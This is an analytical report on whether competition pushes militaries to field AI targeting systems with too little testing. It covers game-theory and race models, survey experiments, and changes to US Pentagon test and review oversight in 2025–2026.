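Suppose two armies each have a new targeting system and must choose whether to test it first or field it immediately. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an untested system's failures do an average of 20 units of harm to the army that fields it, and testing reduces this to 5. If only one army fields early, its temporary lead offsets 10 units of that harm, while the army still testing suffers a further 20. If both field early, neither gets a lead.

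| One army's result | Rival tests | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Test | −5 | −25 |
| Field early | −10 | −20 |

If the rival tests, the army does better by testing too (−5 against −10). If the rival rushes, the army does better by rushing (−20 against −25). Each side does best by copying the other, so they could settle into both testing or both rushing, although each loses four times as much when both rush.

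Since the army does not know what its rival will do, it has to guess. If *p* is the probability that the rival rushes, the expected results are:

Test: −5(1 − *p*) − 25*p* = −5 − 20*p*

Field early: −10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = −10 − 10*p*

Rushing is better only if *p* is above 50 per cent. An army that puts the chance at 40 per cent should test (−13 against −14), and one that puts it at 60 per cent should rush (−16 against −17). A modest change in what one army believes about the other can therefore change its choice, even if neither army's technology has changed.

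If the gain from fielding first rises from 10 to 20, an army that rushes while its rival tests ends up at 0, which is better than the −5 it would get by testing. Rushing is still better if the rival rushes, so it is the best choice whatever the rival does. Both armies then rush and end up at −20, although both would have been at −5 if they had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the version with a gain of 10 an assurance game.

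With a gain of 10, neither army wants to rush if the other is testing, so trustworthy information that the other is testing can be enough to keep both careful. With a gain of 20, the same information does not help, because an army that knows its rival is testing can do better by fielding first, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 5 for fielding early would make testing the better choice, even against a rival that rushed.

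An army with poor test ranges also has more reason to rush, because it loses little by skipping tests. If testing cut the loss from failure to 2 instead of 5, an army with a gain of 10 would rush only if it thought its rival more than 80 per cent likely to do so. If testing cut the loss only to 9, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

These payoffs leave out harm to anyone else. Suppose civilians suffer half the cost of failures and the army ignores that half. It then counts a cost of 10 without testing and 2.5 with it, so rushing becomes its best choice whatever the rival does, even with the original gain of 10. Discounting civilian deaths can therefore turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma.

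### What formal models add

The two armies above can only test or rush. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model competitors who choose how much safety to give up, and they vary what the competitors know about one another. They were thinking of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they say the model can apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

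Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves everyone with 0. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

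If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1, so safety falls with more teams or more enmity. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the next team. This is the highest safety level at which the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting its own safety to overtake the leader.

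The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | μ | Risk of disaster if no one knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

For two bitter rivals with μ at 2, knowing about capabilities raises the risk from zero to 42 per cent. A leader that sees a rival just behind it knows that a little extra caution could lose it the race, while a team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether cutting safety would win. In the last row of the table, where capability matters less and enmity is lower, the race is safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

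This is consistent with the lesson about trustworthy information because the two cases involve different information. In the game between two armies, it is useful to know whether the rival is testing, whereas teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are. An army could publish its test procedures to reassure a rival and still have good reason to hide how well its software finds submarines.

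Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and each one's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

exp(*mkᵢ*) / [exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)]

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. Take two equally capable states, one of which keeps full safety while the other cuts it by half. At *m* = 1, the reckless state wins 62 per cent of the time. At *m* = 6, it wins 95 per cent of the time.

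Races are usually more dangerous when leads are more decisive, because a state then gains more by cutting safety. When information about capabilities is public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6, which means that a moderate lead almost guarantees victory.

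Targeting automation does not look much like such a race, because armies field one version after another, and software that finds trucks a little better this year does not end the competition. Under the model, learning about a rival's capabilities should therefore more often reduce the danger. But another result is that both states invest less in safety when the loser's system can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. That result is relevant to targeting, where both sides normally field their systems.

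Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning them out like sausages. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 such missiles to their own 40. False information about a rival had contributed to a rapid build-up, though the case is more about how many missiles were built than how well they were tested. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and a launch failed that December. This sequence fits the theory, but rockets of the time often failed even without political pressure.

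Whether a state is ahead or behind in a race also affects how early it deploys. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and can deploy it now or wait until they know how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys a risky version while still behind, so the risk to both states falls if it catches up. Helping such a laggard could therefore make both states safer, though few defence ministries would accept this easily.

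Stafford and colleagues also find that work to make the riskiest versions safer can backfire when no one is yet using them, because states become more willing to deploy them. Something similar could happen with targeting software. An army that previously used its software only to sort footage might start using it to propose strikes after halving its error rate.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Secrecy has a different effect in this newer model, where hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. Racing can go on indefinitely if the risk is low, but high risk rules it out. The model is about companies, but states that restrain themselves only as long as their rivals do would face much the same difficulty.

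None of these models includes a test range or a number of trials. Each treats safety as something a state gives up to gain performance or time. In a targeting system, safety and performance are often the same thing, since a drone that strikes a bus it has mistaken for a rocket launcher kills civilians and leaves the launcher in action.

### Would an army want an unreliable weapon?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, points out that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust and secure systems. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he notes that they often demand sturdier equipment than civilian buyers do, even if it is bigger, heavier or harder to use. An army that skips tests may hit its own troops or waste its missiles on decoys. In the game, if failures of an untested system reduced a state's payoff by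 30 instead of 20, testing would be the best choice even against a rival that rushed (−25 against −30).

Commanders also tend to distrust what they cannot predict. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that senior American officers generally want people to stay in the loop, out of "healthy scepticism" about systems that sometimes get things wrong. The Israeli personnel in the simulated targeting task were also wary. A general who does not trust a rushed system can leave it switched off, and it would then bring little advantage.

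In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider whether wars other than those between great powers would push states to deploy AI they cannot fully control. They call this plausible but highly conditional. Much depends on how much safety measures reduce speed and capability, and on whether that loss outweighs the preference for predictable weapons. They treat this as the most speculative part of their study and give no numerical estimates for it.

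Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that adopting military AI too quickly could put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Poorly secured models would give an adversary weaknesses to exploit, and unreliable ones would lead to mistakes in the field. If they are right, Pentagon officials worried about China should want more testing.

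These are good reasons for armies not to rush, but weaker evidence that they won't. An army can avoid an unreliable weapon only if it knows the weapon is unreliable, which it learns by testing. Scharre adds that organisations under pressure may distort their own view of the risk. Armed forces are also used to accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds accounted for almost a third of US military deaths.

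The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. The programme had planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state but carried out only 33, which congressional investigators attributed to schedule pressure. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people.

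A slow bureaucracy does not prevent a state from fielding a system too early. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight. Even so, Scharre (2026) thinks bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold back AI adoption more than ethical concerns do. He wants the Pentagon to move faster, but says its processes for ensuring that AI works will have to catch up.

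### Haste without a rival

The Osprey's programme manager explained the missing tests by saying that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than completing them. He was worried about a budget, not a rival state. The case is strong evidence that a military may cut tests on a lethal machine, but it offers little support for the idea that rivalry causes this.

Budgets can create haste in any programme. If a project slips, legislators may move its money elsewhere, so a manager may prefer an early demonstration to another season of trials. Announced dates can also create haste. The officials setting up the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, for example, will want something to show by its opening date. They won't necessarily cut tests, but such a date would put pressure on them even if China had no drones.

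Elected politicians gain from looking strong, and they can point to a foreign competitor to justify spending. An official who hears inflated claims about China, such as Trump's figure for its military spending, may sincerely believe that there is no time to test a system. Domestic politics and fear of a rival then both push the state to field it early, and it is hard to tell which caused the haste.

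Companies have their own reasons to rush a system into use. A supplier gets paid when it sells a system, while the army and the people near its targets suffer most of the harm if the system fails. Suppose a start-up has enough investor money to last 18 months. A 150-day trial would take up more than a quarter of that time, and the firm could go bankrupt before the army signs a contract. Two start-ups competing for the same contract are in much the same position as the armies in the game, even if both are American. Scharre suspects that this kind of competition played a part in accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots.

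Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using a supposed arms race to loosen standards. They say these companies and organisations have redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" so that a system can appear to meet engineering standards that it does not. They also say that companies have taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept.

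Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Starr later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He proposed it during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not automatically prevent a country from setting limits. The comparison is imperfect because people living under a foreign drone, unlike a power station's neighbours, have no vote in the country that operates it. Khlaaf and Myers West also rely mainly on history and the industry's arguments, and they give no count of tests that have been dropped.

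War also pushes states to field systems sooner. A country under attack may reasonably field a half-tested drone, since it could lose a city by waiting five months. Armies at peace then study the war and conclude that they need the same equipment just as quickly. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars will probably speed up military competition in AI, because armies test systems in them and what works then spreads. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge.

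In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) draws on data about strikes by Russia's Lancet drones and argues that America's problem with military AI is institutional rather than technological, and that scarcity has pushed its adversaries towards more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. Ruzic treats Ukraine as a separate kind of wartime system. Ukraine's methods may not transfer well to a peacetime army, because it lacks the quick feedback that drone crews get at the front.

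These explanations predict different timing for cuts to testing. If rivalry causes the haste, we would expect armies to cut tests after learning that a competitor has fielded a system. If budgets cause it, we would expect the cuts before funding deadlines, whatever the competitor does. Speeches about China don't help distinguish the two, because people who want money or contracts for other reasons make them too.

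### Is it an arms race?

Many of those speeches describe an arms race, but several specialists reject the term. Scharre uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. In an arms race, two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because they are competing with each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, which can reach 20 to 25.

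Scharre accepted that the United States and China compete closely enough for an arms race, but found far too little spending to call it one. One estimate put American research and development on military AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In the interview with Rodriguez five years later, he said AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the budget and described an "adoption competition", won by the force that learns to use the technology best.

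The budget request for 2027 somewhat weakens this argument. The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion, over 40 per cent more than Congress enacted for 2026, including $102.5 billion, or about 7 per cent, for AI and autonomy. Growth on that scale would easily pass Wallace's threshold. But Congress has not approved the request, and the $1.1 trillion in the congressional bills would be an increase of about 9 per cent before inflation. China's military budget has grown roughly in line with its economy. By Wallace's definition, there was still no arms race in December 2026.

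Others object that the term "arms race" does not fit AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, compared AI to electricity in The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* and said that no one talks about "an electricity arms race". The newspaper still used the term in its headline and reported that the rush to build was overtaking ethical questions. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that earlier competitors could see who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, but a technology race has no such simple measure.

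People who reject the term do not necessarily want more caution. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, says it is a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that states could count and cap by treaty. In its view, states are competing over computing power, chip factories and talent. It also argues that China is behind in important areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. An American official who accepted these arguments would see less reason for restraint.

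The definition of a race makes little difference to the danger of poor testing. The game doesn't depend on the size of a budget, so two armies that each spend 1 per cent of their money on AI could still skip their trials. But calling the competition a race can affect what each army expects of the other. In the version with a gain of 10, a minister who hears about a race every day may raise their estimate of the chance that the rival will rush, from 40 to 60 per cent, which makes rushing the better choice. Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2019), warned that the real danger was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

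Scharre does accept the comparison for one kind of competition, over the speed of combat. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made faster but worse decisions. Competing on combat speed differs from racing to field systems, because a state could test a very fast weapon thoroughly before fielding it. But a weapon that acts too fast for people to review its decisions would need better testing than the slower system it replaced, because reviewers would have no chance to catch its mistakes.

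### Do people accept more risk when a rival has the weapon?

Experiments can separate rivalry from other causes by telling only some participants that a rival has a weapon. Horowitz ran an early one in 2016, building on a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons (Carpenter 2016, *How not to measure the public conscience*).

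Horowitz found similar opposition when he gave people no context. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, for example to protect American troops. He said in a talk that moral qualms went away once people heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology, according to the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

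Carpenter objected that the scenarios were all favourable to autonomous weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had told some people the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He acknowledged that he had used a convenience sample and included no scenario in which the weapons were definitely worse. The experiment is therefore evidence that a rival's weapons make people more willing to have their own, but it cannot show that people would accept a less reliable weapon to have it sooner.

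Two newer studies come closer to answering half of that question. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying what they told respondents about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about risk affected support in similar ways in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. This result does not contradict Horowitz's, because an aggressive state does not necessarily have autonomous weapons. An earlier survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested whether concerns about accidents, responsibility and human dignity change public attitudes.

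*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which covered 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and their views on six military uses of AI. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and weapons that kill without human control had the least support in every country. People with hawkish views were more supportive, as were Europeans who distrusted Russia, but the survey did not vary any information about rivals.

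Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as risky were slightly more likely than others to support its military uses, or at least no less likely. They had expected these people to oppose such uses, and they suggest that some respondents think their country cannot do without a dangerous technology. That would fit the theory of rivalry well, but the survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated.

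The best behavioural evidence comes from a non-military game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. These choices resemble the copying in the game between two armies and partly match the gambling by laggards that Stafford and colleagues describe. But participants risk far less than a general does, and no test engineer has to approve their decisions.

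None of these experiments measured verification. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification study varied whether an AI had finished its testing, but not whether an enemy had the same AI. The other surveys asked the public whether they supported a weapon, rather than asking officials how many trials to cancel. A better experiment would give test officials and commanders the same report on a half-finished test program, tell a random half of them that a rival had fielded a similar system, and ask everyone how many of the remaining trials they would still require. Equivalent real-world evidence would be dated records of planned and completed tests, such as the Osprey's 33 completed out of 103 planned, for many targeting systems in more than one country.

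## Has the United States lowered its requirements for testing and review?

American rules still require rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, and President Trump's latest order on military AI repeats that requirement. But since May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered deep cuts to the office that checks the tests, created a board that can waive many of the Pentagon's rules, and told officials that moving too slowly is the greater risk. It is much harder to find out whether any targeting system has gone through fewer trials as a result.

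### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires testers to examine the hardware and software of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, then try the complete weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt its operator for instructions. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. After changes to the weapon, they must check that its critical safety features still work.

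The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the thresholds. Either 100 or 3,000 trials without a failure might satisfy the directive, so the Pentagon could accept much weaker evidence without changing its written policy.

Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Before fielding, the officials must confirm that tests have measured the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, that trained operators can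 understand it and switch it off, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

Whether a weapon is exempt from this senior review as semi-autonomous depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it. Tan points out that some weapons that can attack on their own count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operator makes the final decision to attack. Commanders would need the senior officials' approval to let the drone attack without that decision, even if the drone itself had not changed.

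The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive. Congress appears to have added a check on such waivers in its 2026 defense act. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, headed section 1061, creates a notification requirement, and Omar (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, cites section 1061 of the 2026 act as changing the reporting rules for autonomous weapons.

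Outsiders know very little about how the Pentagon has used the senior review. A spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, that the Pentagon had not yet required the review for any weapon. In August 2023 an official told DefenseScoop (2023) that the process had started under the new version, but would not give details because they were classified. Without a public count for the years before 2025, no one outside the government can tell whether reviews have since become rarer or quicker.

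### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after several embarrassing weapon failures. The office judges whether a weapon works in combat conditions and reports to Congress, so lawmakers do not have to rely on the service that wants the weapon. It also approves test plans for the largest programmes.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink by more than half. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the order and would have 30 civilian and 15 military staff after it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts. That is more than the official's total for all staff, so the two counts must cover different groups.

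Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly, Military Times (2025) reported. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review of the changes, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), on 30 June. It found that the testing office had less capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems, partly because it had lost many of the "action officers" who assess individual programmes. At the size Hegseth ordered, the testing office has almost four weapon systems for every member of staff, including managers and administrators. Breaking Defense quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented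 shortfalls".

The gap in oversight is widest for weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly. About 110 programmes were using the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that skips some of the usual steps, but only 15 of them were on the test office's oversight list in February 2026, Military Times (2026) reported. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes.

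The other 95 or so still have to be tested if they include autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 applies whichever purchasing route a programme takes. But under the directive, the test office evaluates only the weapons under its oversight. For the rest, the service that wants a weapon can also judge whether the tests were good enough.

The cuts could matter more after a weapon enters service, because under the directive the test office decides how much new testing some software changes need. Targeting software may change every few months, so a smaller office would have to make these decisions more often.

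The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that 99 programmes had come off DOT&E's oversight list and that the Army's new rifle had lost operational test oversight. The public can also see less of the office's work. DOT&E published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* in March 2026, but on 30 July it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which POGO considers an apparent breach of federal law.

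Civilian-harm specialists help commanders foresee harm to civilians and learn from it after a strike. Directive 3000.09 gives them no role in approving weapons, so having fewer of them would not change any testing requirement. It could, however, make mistaken strikes harder to discover. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to this work, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

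### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders an AI strategy. In a passage headed "Speed Wins", the Department of War (2026) tells its staff to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling officials to accept systems that sometimes do the wrong thing. But the strategy does not define the word, and the sentences around it are about adoption rates and how fast the Pentagon learns, so he may have meant agreement among the department's many offices. In either case, he made no exception for targeting, where a badly aligned system can get people killed.

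Another passage calls for eliminating "blockers" and lists test and evaluation alongside data sharing, network approvals, contracting and hiring. The sentence's muddled grammar allows two readings. It starts with blockers *to* data sharing, so Hegseth may have wanted to remove obstacles to testing as well. But it ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself an obstacle. This harsher reading fits the paragraph better, since Hegseth goes on to ask officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

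To clear the blockers, the under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than law, so on a plain reading the board could waive the directive's testing rules, which the deputy secretary's waiver for urgent need does not cover. The under secretary also oversees test standards for autonomous weapons. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers. The board's authority does not prove that it has ever waived a test for a weapon.

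Hegseth also wanted the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. That may be enough time to test an office assistant, but it is too short for a long series of live trials. Testers could run thousands of stored questions through a new model in a month, but they would struggle to learn how a headquarters staff handles the model's mistakes during long shifts.

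The Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The principles apply to software such as Maven as well as to weapons. A general-purpose model has no well-defined use until someone chooses one, and staff will keep finding new uses. The strategy leaves the principles in place but orders the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new priorities.

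Hegseth told the AI office to track how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and effect. He did not ask for error rates. A measure of mission effect might capture some mistakes, but a program that proposes many wrong targets could still score well on speed and use.

Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services were to permit "any lawful use". This term does not cancel any test, but it limits a supplier's power to forbid certain uses, and a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. Anthropic refused such terms in a dispute early in 2026. It judged that the most advanced models, called frontier models, were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon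 is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such a weapon.

Some parts of the strategy could lead to more testing. The Swarm Forge project brings combat units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI, and Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation. Hegseth also wanted operators to get software early and send feedback within days. Early use and quick feedback might expose more faults in an attack drone flown at practice targets than a year of paperwork would, but they would work less well for software that proposes buildings as targets.

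### What Trump ordered in June

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires them to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

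The memorandum defines a controllable system as one whose operation and results people can monitor and correct. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended conditions. Robustness is a demanding standard for an image-recognition model trained in one region, although the memorandum does not say how much performance a system may lose and still count as robust.

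Trump also gave the defense secretary and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. These orders would strengthen verification if officials carry them out. They suggest that the administration does not regard all testing as red tape, and they are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's list of blockers.

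The memorandum replaced one that President Biden signed in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is more critical, but its charge of "lip service" concerns constitutional rights and privacy, not weapons tests. A more practical weakness is that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who will provide it, as Small Wars Journal noted in a later article.

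### Has the Pentagon updated the directive?

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December there was no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the update without announcing it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can judge only the 2023 version.

Gallego had warned in June that 90 days might be too short to analyse the dangers of a rewrite. In his letter (Gallego, 2026), he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons or target-recommendation software from causing attacks on American troops. He also argued that an enemy could trick a "hastily fielded" weapon into causing an incident so that the country hosting American forces would restrict their access. He set a deadline of 26 June for answers.

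In response to such concerns, a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text does not support this, since it permits autonomous weapons that have senior approval or fall under an exception. The official may have been describing the military's practice, which a new directive or a single approval could change.

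Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first. His reasons were much like Scharre's for thinking that armies dislike unpredictable weapons. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said any AI policy could be out of date within six months, and that its writers had to consider what adversaries were doing.

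NSPM-11 also requires a review of the directive every year. The 2023 revision came after a decade, and Horowitz told reporters at the time that bureaucratic deadlines had prompted it, according to Breaking Defense. Annual reviews could keep the testing rules current as software changes every few months. They would also give officials more chances to loosen the rules, and the Pentagon can revise the directive without approval from Congress.

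While the Pentagon was supposed to be revising the directive, Bloomberg reported on the department's new targeting doctrine, the unpublished April document under which AI could start some steps of an attack with people supervising. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), from the state-funded Russian outlet Life.ru, presents the change as handing the choice of targets to AI, which overstates what Bloomberg reportedly found. Doctrine guides how commanders use their tools but does not set the tests those tools must pass. Still, if software will start actions that people used to start, testers need to know how often it starts the wrong one.

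### Recording refusals as risks

In late September, Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the purchase and use of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

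*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a revised memo of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The memo also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. An earlier version sent them through a deputy general counsel and assigned that deputy to help coordinate a review before fielding.

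The memo keeps legal reviews but changes the incentives for the people who approve weapons. If an officer refuses a jammer because it might disrupt a nearby civilian airport, the refusal now goes on record as a risk, and the officer may have to defend it to a task force whose job is to get such equipment into use. Vincent describes no equivalent record for an approval that turns out badly, so an officer who wants to avoid trouble would have a reason to approve.

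Hegseth has a good argument for speed here, because unidentified drones have been flying over American bases and a commander who waits months for approval has no protection in the meantime. The targets are machines, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defences of this kind from the senior review. Recording refusals the same way would be much more dangerous for software that proposes people as targets.

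### Needless delay or needed safeguards?

Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought that shrinking the test office could get weapons into service faster, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. A slow review can still find important faults, so to show that the time was wasted, the Pentagon would need to compare the months the office's work added to programmes with the number of faults it found that the services had missed.

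The GAO audit is the best evidence that the cuts removed something useful, because it measures staff and oversight rather than relying on speeches. It shows that the test office does less checking, but not that the services run fewer tests. A service could run every planned trial of a new drone with no one from the test office present. The service might then choose easy conditions or leave a bad result out of its report, and no one outside the service would notice.

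Lawmakers have trouble getting answers too. When Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wanted to ask in an open hearing who had validated LUCAS, an American attack drone, the witness offered a classified briefing on the system, according to a transcript from Capitol Releases. The name of the office that checked the drone seems much less sensitive than the details of how it finds its targets, which are reasonable to keep secret because an enemy could use them to fool it.

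Members of both parties have tried to put some of the rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence authorisation bill for 2027 that would write the directive's review process into statute and set criteria for testing. According to Arms Control Association, the bill would also require:

- a way for operators to supervise a weapon and stop it
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
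- a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

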